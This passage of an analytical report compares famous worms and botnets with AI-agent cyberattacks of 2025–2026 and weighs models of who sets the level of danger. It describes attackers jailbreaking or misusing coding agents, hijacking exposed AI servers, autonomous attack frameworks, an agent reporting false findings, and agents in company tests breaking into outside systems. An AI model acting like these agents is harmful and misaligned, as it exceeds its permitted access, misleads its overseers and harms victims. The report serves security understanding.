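| Limits or off-switch | Signed updates gave the makers control | Target checks, end date, limits on USB copying | A domain name, perhaps by accident | A file that protected one computer at a time | Companies could cancel stolen tokens |
| Spread beyond the target | Millions of computers, no specific target | About 40,000 computers outside Iran | About 150 countries, no specific target | From Ukraine to companies worldwide | Hundreds of packages, no specific target |
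| Loss | Unknown | About 1,000 centrifuges, cause not confirmed | Billions of dollars | $10 billion | Unknown, at least $8.5 million |

### Did careful people make the worst programs?

How carefully a team worked did not predict how much its program cost victims. Stuxnet's developers were the most careful, and their program did little harm outside its target. Conficker's developers protected their botnet better than almost anyone before them but hardly used it. One of the two costliest programs came from a team that prepared thoroughly, and the other came from a team that couldn't keep track of its own ransom payments.

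Skill and resources explain the damage somewhat better. If the official attributions are right, states made the two costliest worms, and no lone amateur made any of the four whose makers have been named or plausibly described. But Stuxnet is a serious exception, since it probably had the largest budget of the five and was not one of the two costliest. Its makers took more care to spare others than NotPetya's did. Both teams could identify the organisations they wanted to hit, but only Stuxnet's made its program check for the right machinery before doing damage, while NotPetya destroyed whatever it reached.

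The makers' skill and resources only partly explain the damage these programs did. Resources helped some makers reach a great many computers or break into a difficult target, but the harm to bystanders depended largely on what the makers programmed the software to do once it got there. WannaCry and NotPetya made computers unusable within minutes or hours, whereas Conficker left millions of them running.

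Five cases can't support much more than that. The list includes only worms that became famous, so it leaves out skilled ones that nobody noticed and clumsy ones that failed. A single change could also alter the pattern. If Conficker's operators had ordered their bots to erase every disk, criminals would probably top the list of losses. Going back before 2004 would add the Morris worm, which *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024) describes as a graduate student's out-of-control prank that infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. One person with few resources could do that to a small and poorly defended network.

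EternalBlue also makes it harder to divide the makers into careful and careless. The NSA, a large, secretive organisation with every reason to guard its tools, used the exploit for years without causing an outbreak, as far as is publicly known. But it kept the flaw secret from the one company that could fix it, and then lost control of the exploit. After the leak, a North Korean group added the exploit to an unremarkable piece of ransomware and shut down hospital departments. The group was reckless, but it did not need the skill to develop the exploit itself.

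## Observed attacks that used AI agents

Attackers who use someone else's tool, as WannaCry's makers did, can now also have an AI agent operate it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing an action, carrying it out, and using the result to choose the next one. Anyone who attacks with an agent is delegating, because the agent takes steps that no person has approved.

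The attacks that security firms call "AI-powered" vary widely in how much work the attackers delegated to a model. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, some attackers used a model only to write a program, some had it carry out tasks on their orders, and some had it plan most of a break-in.

### Individuals

Bill and Jones (2026), in *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell*, analysed a program that an attacker had placed on a honeypot run by their employer, the security firm Darktrace. The program generated internet addresses, looked for websites with a flaw called React2Shell and installed software on them that mined the cryptocurrency Monero. The attacker's mining pool, a service that combines many computers' work and shares out the proceeds, publishes statistics for each account. Bill and Jones used these to find that 91 machines were earning a combined £1.33 a day and that the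 campaign had made about £5 in total.

Each machine brought in about a penny and a half a day, a more direct income figure than most for computer crime. The ZeroAccess botnet made more than twice as much per computer from fake clicks.

The evidence that AI wrote the program is weaker. The code was full of explanatory comments, which people who write malware usually leave out, and a detection tool classified parts of it as probably written by a language model. Bill and Jones inferred from the finished program that a single session with a model had been enough to write it. Nothing suggests that a model chose victims or ran any part of the attack. The program didn't copy itself, so the attacker probably used a separate tool to spread it.

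According to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026), a Russian-speaking attacker known as "bandcampro" used Gemini CLI, an AI agent made by Google, to set up and run a botnet of eight computers in one dental clinic and to get into the clinic's database. The security firm TrendAI obtained logs of the attacker's requests and the agent's actions in 200 sessions from March and April 2026. The agent suggested improvements 59 times without being asked. It also helped move the botnet to a new control server in six minutes.

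According to the logs, the attacker supervised the agent closely, in about six sessions a day for a month. The agent mostly reduced the attacker's workload. Everything needed to recreate the control system fitted into three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes. TrendAI warned that seizing a server achieves less when the attacker can replace it so quickly.

An earlier case did far more harm. The security firm ThreatDown (2026) describes how a criminal used Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to automate "reconnaissance, credential harvesting, and network penetration at scale". The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic, which reported the abuse in August 2025, counted at least 17 victims and said that some ransom demands exceeded $500,000, but it gave no total for what the victims paid. The criminal, apparently working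 alone, threatened more organisations than one person could easily have handled by hand.

### A market in stolen AI access

Large language models are expensive to run, so access to them is worth stealing. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) described a criminal business that sold stolen access. Bots searched the internet for AI servers that anyone could use. Within two to eight hours, a second set of machines tested what each server could do. The business then used a website to resell access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% below the normal price. It advertised on chat services and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

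The price is weak evidence that the AI access for sale was real. Herley and Florêncio doubted offers of cheap stolen cards because a seller with a working card would use it. Their objection applies less to AI access, since a language model's output can't be spent like money. A discount of about half is also what one might expect for stolen access that works.

Cohen and Fogel's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, but these were attempts to get in, and nobody has published the number of sales. Some of the sessions belonged to a separate campaign, which accounted for 60% of the traffic by late January. The researchers traced the marketplace to somebody calling themselves "Hecker", who appeared to be connected with a service that others had accused of denial-of-service attacks on its competitors. Mirai's creators had used such attacks against their own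 competitors.

The attackers in this operation used ordinary scanning programs, not AI agents, to steal access to AI systems. The buyers may have used that access for attacks or for harmless tasks.

### An agent designed to run on other people's servers

In the summer of 2026, Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar captured instructions that combined stolen AI access with an attack tool. Their honeypot posed as an unprotected AI service, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). The attackers mistook the honeypot for a working model and sent it everything it would have needed to run their attack.

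The instructions described about 74 tools, including programs for scanning the internet, breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling a botnet. The stolen model was supposed to choose a tool. The attackers' software would then run it against a victim and return the result so the model could choose the next one. This could continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The goals were to collect passwords and install cryptocurrency miners.

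*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the AI server was meant to do the planning, while the scanning and mining would affect separate victims. Some accounts instead give the impression that the agent turned AI servers into miners. A day after the first request, another arrived from a different address with a hidden script for installing mining software. The script seemed to be intended for camera servers, and it also concealed the miner and erased logs.

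The honeypot recorded the requests but executed none of them, so this case does not demonstrate that the agent could operate autonomously. The recording provides no evidence that the agent infected any machines or could have continued for 100 steps, let alone 100,000. People had built the tools, written the instructions and set the goals. Symantec found no new attack techniques, but argued that having a model direct familiar ones reduces the skill an attacker needs.

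Sysdig, another security firm, recorded a similar tool that did receive answers from a model. The attacker had found someone else's AI server and used it to direct the tool, which makes hundreds of requests to the model per attack. This is better evidence that criminals can run attacks using other people's servers, but it doesn't confirm the far greater independence described in the instructions that Symantec captured.

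AI servers can also be useful to criminals who have no interest in AI. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes an attack in which a machine that connected a company's programs to AI models ended up mining Monero. The attacker may have gotten in by guessing a password, but Darktrace couldn't confirm it.

### Careless owners of AI servers

The server in Sysdig's case ran Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own hardware, which doesn't require a password by default. The server's owner had made it reachable from the internet, so anyone, including the attacker, could use it without exploiting a software flaw.

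Owners of such servers now help attackers unintentionally and may never learn of it, as was the case for owners of unpatched computers used by worms and botnets. The open mail relays of the 1990s are an even closer parallel because they too served strangers by default, until their owners learned of the problem from blacklists.

If someone steals access to a company's AI server, the company will see extra charges if it has a paid account at an AI provider. Someone who runs a model on their own machine gets no invoice, and may notice only that the machine has become slow. The theft also weakens AI providers' safeguards, because they can ban abusive customers but not somebody who is using a stranger's server.

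Attackers are searching for these servers on a large scale. According to Markovic, Symantec's honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen access keys or probes for files that might contain secrets. Cohen and Fogel found that attacks typically began within hours of a server appearing in a public search engine for internet-connected devices. However, a honeypot can't show how many real servers attackers have taken over.

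### State-linked groups

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

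The agent sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic could see how the group used its model, so it had unusually good evidence of how the work was divided between the attackers and the agent. But it published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its account.

By late 2026, attackers no longer had to rely on one company's commercial agent. ARTEX is a free tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. It appeared in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). An operator gives it a goal, and a main agent divides the work among other agents that plan or carry out individual steps. The agents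 all record their findings in a shared store.

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports the security firm CrowdStrike's findings about Vapor Panda, an espionage group linked to China. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had got far enough to install a back door at nine of the organisations.

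Transcripts recovered by CrowdStrike show that a person intervened at decision points with instructions in Chinese. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file from 2022 containing keys to the organisation's mail server, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. The operator also supplied a key, apparently from a 2024 email leak, that helped the agent reach the internal network. The agent did a lot of work in these attacks, and in one its planning components processed 1.4 billion tokens (fragments of text), but it got into the Greek network using material that people had obtained earlier.

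Microsoft linked ARTEX to another Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, which compromised the software company ConnectWise. The Hacker News reported that the group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. That figure counts attempts, and the number of customers whose accounts the attackers entered is not clear from it. In several attacks, the attackers gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

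Zorz also describes a slower campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which Kaspersky investigated. The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day, then did nothing for two weeks. When they resumed, they used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework. Its agent secured lasting access within two minutes and spent the next five hours mapping the network. A few days later, the agent moved between computers, copied passwords and exported a database in less than an hour.

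The model in that campaign ran on the attackers' own server. The program on the victims' computers contained no AI and only ran the commands it received, so the system worked like an ordinary botnet, except that a model wrote most of the commands. The attackers restarted the server mainly during business hours, which suggests that people were running it. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers spoke Chinese but did not connect them to any known group, so a state may not have been behind the campaign.

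### Criminal groups with the same tools

Criminals used ARTEX for profit during the same months. The FBI's alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people. This confirmed theft was on a much larger scale than the mining campaign or the dental clinic case. The FBI also wrote that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once.

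An attacker seeking money used cooperating AI agents to obtain thousands of login details in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. They reportedly used a system called exploit_agent, which worked without help but left conspicuous traces (Otto, 2026). Three weeks later, The Hacker News wrote that people had still chosen the targets and overseen the runs in the campaigns documented so far. The two statements may be compatible if "fully automated" refers only to the technical steps of the attack, since somebody still had to build the system and give it a purpose.

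ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others already had copies. The Hacker News cites a search of internet records from June to late November that found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, nine-tenths of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers. The later panels do suggest that the developer withdrew the code too late to stop its spread, and withdrawing Mirai's code would probably have failed for the same reason.

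### Agents that escaped from tests

Some agents broke into outside systems without anyone intending an attack. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents being tested reached systems outside the test environment, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed such break-ins.

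The security firm Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* (2026) treats three summer incidents at different AI companies as one problem, in which more autonomy gives more opportunities for abuse. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* (2026) more usefully distinguishes incidents by their barriers. In one incident a real barrier failed, in two somebody had set the barrier up wrongly, and in the last there was no barrier. This distinction matters because an agent breaking a real barrier is evidence of what it can do, while a missing barrier is mainly evidence of how people ran the test.

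The Morris worm of 1988 is the obvious precedent for these incidents, but its author was a student. AI companies have security teams and presumably watch their tests more closely than most people watch an agent, which suggests that amateurs are not the only ones who lose control. The companies are well placed to explain the incidents because they hold detailed records of what their agents did, but outsiders can only judge what the companies choose to publish.

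### Who delegated what

| Delegator | Left to the AI | Kept by people | Confirmed result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual miner | Writing the program | Running the attack | 91 machines, £1.33 a day | Strong on income, weaker on AI's role |
| "bandcampro" | Setting up and operating a botnet | Frequent instructions | 8 computers in one clinic | Session logs |
| Extortionist, 2025 | Much of the break-in work | Choice of goal | At least 17 organisations | AI provider's account |
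| Sellers of AI access | Nothing known | Running the business | Access offered for resale, sales unknown | Honeypots and the sellers' website |
| Mining agent's operators | Up to 100,000 steps, by design | Tools, instructions, goal | None | Captured instructions only |
| Chinese group, 2025 | 80–90% of the work | A few decisions per campaign | A small number of about 30 targets | AI provider's account |
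| Vapor Panda | Planning and carrying out attacks | Targets, stolen keys, key decisions | Back doors at 9 of over 200 targets | Recovered transcripts |
| CyberStrikeAI's users | Most work after entry | First break-in, timing | Control of networks, stolen data | Investigation of victims' systems |
| AI companies | Tasks inside a test | Test design and barriers | Access to outside systems | Companies' own disclosures |

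### The official warnings

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen the rise since September and attributed it to attack frameworks used with cheap open models or with AI access bought from illegal resellers. It named ARTEX as the most prominent framework and listed five others. The agents were fast, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

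Three weeks earlier, the same agency had seemed to expect the rise to come later. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more flaws with AI's help, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding increase in exploitation. Both accounts can be right, because the attacks the NCSC described in late November relied on old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

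The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (A presidential order requires the bureau to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence".) The warning describes attacks on government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. It advises organisations to let software cut off stolen accounts and infected systems immediately, and to have people review the decision afterwards.

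None of these warnings gives the number of attacks. Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no suspects and announced no arrests. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not separate attempts from break-ins. The agencies' accounts also aren't fully independent, because they all refer to ARTEX and may describe some of the same attacks.

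Part of the rise in observed attacks may come from better recognition. The FBI says that ARTEX can include "artex" in the name it sends to websites, so investigators who know the word can search for it. They would have had more trouble recognising an attacker who used an ordinary chatbot for advice in 2025. But the rapid spread of the frameworks and the detailed investigations by CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Kaspersky make it unlikely that better recognition explains the whole increase.

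AI companies' records have a different bias. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those for which it had enough detail. It found that the account holders, taken together, used AI in every stage of an attack. The sample shows the variety of uses well, but it can't show how common each one is or what people do with models that run on their own computers.

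### Old worms or later botnets

These attacks served similar purposes to the botnets that appeared after 2004. The attackers wanted money, passwords or secrets, and most could give the software new orders. No documented attack consisted of an AI agent copying itself from computer to computer. The agent in Symantec's honeypot was designed to keep finding and infecting new victims, but it would have done so from the attackers' own system.

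Many attacks that used AI agents behave more like the earlier worms. They move quickly, try known weaknesses on many targets and attract attention. The NCSC described the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect. Like the early worms, they also spread from one author to another as published code.

The noise fits the profit model, which favours quiet software only where a lost machine is hard to replace. An attacker who can rebuild a control server in six minutes loses little when somebody finds it. Using a stranger's AI server also moves much of the cost to its owner. Being discovered the next day matters little to a thief who needs only a few hours to copy a database. But a cryptocurrency miner's income depends on how long it stays on each machine, which may be why the script sent to Symantec's honeypot hid its own traces.

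The closest historical match is therefore probably 2003, when Sobig spread in conspicuous outbreaks but left behind computers that could relay spam. That comparison could soon be out of date. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might prioritize stealth, and investigators may already be missing some quiet agents, just as Symantec's count of scanning bots left out bots that only sent spam.

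## Does the least careful user set the level of danger?

With AI agents, many people now have the same autonomous tool, which is the situation the least-cautious-delegator model describes. Writing the model as a formula makes it easier to separate the part that is almost certainly true from the part that depends on who the attackers are.

### The chance that somebody is reckless

Suppose n people have the same tool, and each has a probability p of doing something reckless with it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person does is

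P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 1,000 users and a probability of 0.001 each, P is about 63%. With 10,000 users, it is above 99.9%. If the original 1,000 users all became twice as careful, P would fall only to 39%. They would have to become about twenty times as careful to lower it to 5%.

In this form, all users are equally careful, so the danger comes from their number. To single out the least careful user, we have to let the probabilities differ. If 999 users are never reckless and the last has a 63% chance of being reckless, P is again 63%, but the other 999 can't reduce it by taking more care. A regulator who knew only P couldn't tell whether to look for one person or to improve everybody's habits.

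The formula also assumes that users go wrong independently, but users of the same product often share its settings, so they may go wrong together. If a bad default had a 0.1% chance each year of making all 1,000 users reckless at once, the expected number of incidents would still be one a year, but trouble would be much rarer and would come as a thousand incidents on the same day. Mirai's victims were closer to this case, since most of the passwords it guessed were factory settings.

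### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to people who mean well. Each of several people can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research, and each wants to do so only if the benefits outweigh the harm. But each person's estimate contains a random error. Because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the step is taken, someone may take a harmful step even when the average estimate is right, and the chance of this rises with the number of people.

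In the example, the true value of the step is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. With five people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%.

One historical case resembles the release of a worm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting and thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

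The curse and the least-cautious-delegator model describe different failures. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good, so their remedies are to share information, hold a vote or leave the decision to an existing institution. These remedies wouldn't restrain a bank thief, who is ignoring the public interest rather than misjudging it. They also assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. That is reasonable for publishing source code, which is equally useful to attackers whoever posts it, but not for running a botnet, where the results depend heavily on skill. The curse therefore fits people who release attack tools better than people who use them. ARTEX's developer may well have expected a free testing tool to help defenders, but that one person's decision to release it was enough to supply attackers too.

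Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their advice, because many people who acted alone against the majority did a lot of good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The history of worms probably has the opposite bias, because a program that escapes and does nothing leaves little trace.

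### The weakest link

People who work in security often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, builds on earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer to explain when this is true, using the example of a city protected by walls. In the weakest-link case, attackers can climb over a wall at its lowest point, so only the smallest contribution counts. In the "total effort" case, the wall's strength depends on all the builders' combined work. In the "best shot" case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so the city's safety depends on the largest contribution.

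In the weakest-link case, the person who gains least from the wall relative to the cost of building it sets the height for everyone. The others have no reason to build higher, because the extra stones would be wasted. If people's costs differ, adding people makes the system less reliable, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone whose costs are very high. If everyone is identical, adding people changes nothing, whereas in the formula for P a larger number of people is enough to increase the danger.

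Varian's model is also about defenders who share one system, whereas the least-cautious-delegator model is about people who each operate their own software. A careful delegator's effort still prevents that delegator's own accidents, even when someone else is careless.

The weakest-link model describes even defence poorly on the open internet. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that most internet users appear to go unharmed each year, which would be strange if one lapse were enough to ruin them. It argues that an attacker who targets everyone at once faces the sum of their efforts. Each secured computer means one fewer victim, and once enough are secured, the attack is no longer profitable.

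*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* develops the point with arithmetic. If two million criminals were attacking two billion internet users, each criminal would have a thousand users to attack and could not give each one much attention. Criminals also have to find the people worth robbing. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts to make money, the criminal has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Many careless people are safe because finding them would cost more than a criminal could steal from them.

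The idea of a weakest link fits better inside a company. One unpatched computer could let NotPetya into the whole network, so the safety of the other machines could depend on the least protected one.

### Counting the harm

P measures whether something reckless happens and leaves out how much damage it does. If user i has a probability pᵢ of being reckless and would then cause harm hᵢ, the expected harm is

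H = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ.

The least careful user has the highest probability p of causing harm, but contributes most to the total harm H only if the damage h they can do isn't much smaller than it is for other people. Careful groups that can do a thousand times as much damage may account for most of H, even though they rarely do anything unplanned. They may also cause harm on purpose, in which case their p is high too, however well they supervise their software.

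Suppose a thousand careless users each take over 100 computers and lose them after a day, while one organised group takes over 100,000 computers and keeps them for 200 days. Then a better tool lets each careless user take over 50 times as many computers, while the group stays as it was.

| | Computers taken over | Days held | Machine-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 careless users | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
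| One organised group | 100,000 | 200 | 20,000,000 |
| 1,000 careless users with 50 times the reach | 5,000,000 | 1 | 5,000,000 |

At first the group has 200 times as many machine-days as all the careless users combined. After the careless users' reach grows fiftyfold, the group still has four times as many. If machine-days measure the harm, as they roughly do for spam or stolen passwords, the careless users don't set the level of danger in either case.

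The result is different for a flood of traffic or a program that erases disks, where the number of computers matters more than how long anyone holds them. Both sides start with 100,000 computers, and the better tool gives the careless users fifty times as many as the other side. This assumes that the careless users all act on the same day. If they acted on random days throughout the year, they would hold an average of only about 270 computers at a time before the improvement and 13,700 after it. Something would have to prompt them to act together, such as the publication of a new exploit.

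If the organised group also gets the better tool and multiplies its reach by 50, it is again 200 times ahead in machine-days. So the spread of a powerful tool shifts the danger towards careless people only if the tool helps them more than it helps the professionals.

*Who Should We Fear More* uses a mathematical model of biological attacks to describe one way this could happen. An attacker has to complete a series of steps, and more powerful attackers are more likely to succeed at each. In the model, a powerful actor is the likely culprit in any given attack, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

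A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every powerful one, and that a weak actor succeeds at each step 10% of the time and a powerful one 90%. If an attack takes five steps and everyone tries once, the expected number of successes is 0.01 for the weak actors together and 0.59 for the powerful one. If it takes two steps, the expected numbers are 10 and 0.81. Removing three steps therefore multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by 1,000 and the powerful actor's by about 1.4.

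The leak of EternalBlue removed one of the hardest steps in writing a fast worm, but no wave of successful amateurs followed. The two famous worms that used the exploit came from groups linked to states. Evidently, either the other steps still mattered or most people with the exploit preferred to use it quietly.

### Three ways to read the history

The history can be read as refuting the model. States and organised groups were behind most of the costliest cases since 2004, while thousands of people modified public bot programs without doing comparable damage. *Computers at Risk*, an influential 1991 report, had already warned of "patient and motivated" adversaries with extensive money, staff and technology, according to Lawfare.

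This reading counts against the strict claim that the least careful person does the most harm, but careless attackers can still do harm. WannaCry's makers took little operational care and still shut down hospital departments. Daniel Kaye's faulty version of Mirai crashed German customers' routers and cut off their connections, whereas a more competent attacker would have infected the routers and left the connections working.

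Another reading is that the least careful user sets the level of danger only for accidents. A thief has to turn access into money, which limits how much damage a clumsy one can do. Accidents don't have this limit because nobody needs to profit from them. The Morris worm fits this reading, as do the AI agents that escaped from company tests.

But those agents belonged to some of the best-resourced organisations in the world. Both p and h matter even for accidents, because the size of an accident depends on what gets loose, and capable organisations usually hold the most powerful systems. An amateur who never supervises a weak program may be less dangerous than a laboratory that makes one mistake in a thousand tests of a very strong one.

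The remaining reading is that careful attackers depend on owners who neglect security. Conficker spread through computers whose owners hadn't installed an available patch. Spammers relied first on badly configured mail servers and then on home computers, and criminals now use AI servers that have no password. Researchers have observed this dependence many times, so this is the best supported of the three readings for botnets.

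The least careful owner doesn't set the level of danger in a botnet. Mirai had about 600,000 devices at its peak, so securing the worst protected one would have barely reduced its size. The danger depends on how many devices are insecure, which makes this Varian's total-effort case rather than his weakest-link case. The owner of a web camera also hasn't delegated anything to the botmaster, and may not know that the camera can run other people's programs. Someone who leaves an AI server open is somewhat closer to a careless delegator, because the server will carry out a stranger's instructions as readily as its owner's.

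The last two readings are compatible. Botmasters get their machines through owners' carelessness, and accidents cause much of the unplanned harm.

### Why history may be a poor guide

All three readings assume that the relation between skill and intention will stay roughly as it was. Dario Amodei argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could change it. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and has a commercial interest in how governments treat AI, but his argument doesn't depend on his position.

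Large-scale destruction takes both ability and a motive, and Amodei suggests the two rarely go together. Someone able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable and disciplined personality, and a promising career to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill. There are exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. But if AI can guide anyone through the work of a virologist, it will "break the correlation between ability and motive" by giving the loner an expert's ability.

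Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who want to kill at random may not choose biology, even if it becomes possible. The weapon could infect its user, and the work could take months of patience that most such people don't have. He answers that this is flimsy protection because the motive has to arise only once among millions of people over several years, which corresponds to a very large n in the formula for P.

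Biology provides little evidence because attacks have been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes this mostly to technological limits and says that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes a different view from Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson. They think the focus on a lone virus terrorist has left threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined. Amodei partly shares this concern, writing that we should probably worry substantially more about larger, established actors using AI to seize power.

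Computer crime provides a rough test of what happens when more people gain the ability to do harm. Once Mirai's source code was public, other people used it to build their own botnets, and some caused far more disruption than they intended. A powerful tool did reach people with less restraint, but nobody is known to have used Mirai to try to kill large numbers of people.

That record is less reassuring than it looks because so few people were involved. Suppose one person in a million would use such an ability for mass murder. A group of 1,000 botmasters would have a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while ten million AI users would include about ten. Decades could therefore have passed without a murderous botmaster whether Amodei is right or wrong.

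Two other differences make botnets a weak test of his argument. Computer crime never required a doctorate, and several of the people who built the largest denial-of-service botnets were teenagers or barely older, so ability and restraint were never closely linked. Owners can also reinstall the software on an infected computer. Amodei ranks biology as a much greater risk than cyberattacks for similar reasons: cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

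AI could reduce some kinds of accidental harm. With expert help from AI, Kaye might have noticed that his program would crash the routers. Customers would then have kept their connections, but he would also have gained a much larger botnet.

### The case for defences and gradual adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come to nearly the opposite conclusion from Amodei about where to put the effort. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and that societies will have time to adapt as it spreads over decades. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and not to give larger jobs to systems that misbehave in small ones.

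They also doubt that AI companies can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is advertising shoes or trying to steal a password, because the harm comes from how an attacker combines many innocent steps. The main defences should therefore be between the attacker and the victim, such as mail filters and browser warnings. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone exploits them.

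The history supports much of this. Filters and blacklists stopped most of Storm's emails without anyone controlling who could write spam software, and defenders got better over time. But the argument about slow adoption is weak for attackers. A hospital that uses an unreliable agent suffers from its mistakes, while most of the harm from an attacker's agent falls on strangers. Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its publication.

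Defences can also exist without reaching the people who need them. Two months before the WannaCry outbreak, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but many hospitals hadn't installed it. Gradual adaptation is little help if victims take years to respond to attackers who adapt in weeks.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in cybersecurity. They now think it plausible that AI will help attackers more than defenders. They still maintain that problems will become visible before they become catastrophic, and point out that escaped agents attracted wide attention while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

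*AI is not normal technology* objects to their argument that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects are gradual. The objection is fair, because a technology can arrive slowly and still do something new. The case for better defences still holds, since they would be useful whether or not AI is normal.

In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports that experts believe familiar security and policy choices can largely control the risks. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that AI executives who expect a major cyberattack within a year are repeating a prediction that has failed for thirty years. In *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that AI's boosters and fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a normal part of life. Lawson would presumably not accept this agreement as evidence, since he objects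 to treating the worries of serious people that way. But the next prediction could still be right despite thirty years of failures, especially if attackers' abilities have changed.

Varian's model of attackers helps show where the disagreement lies. Each side compares the cost of its effort with what it has at stake. If the ratio of cost to stake is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacks continue.

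Suppose the ratio is 0.2 for a hospital and 0.3 for a gang, so the gang stays away. AI then halves the gang's costs, its ratio falls to 0.15, and it attacks. If AI also halves the hospital's costs, the hospital's ratio falls to 0.1 and the gang gives up again. Narayanan and Kapoor's hopes depend on defenders getting that second reduction soon enough. Amodei fears that in biology they can't, because a disease spreads by itself while a vaccine has to reach people one by one. The model assumes an attacker who weighs costs against gains, so it hardly applies to someone set on destruction whatever the cost.

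### What to do about it

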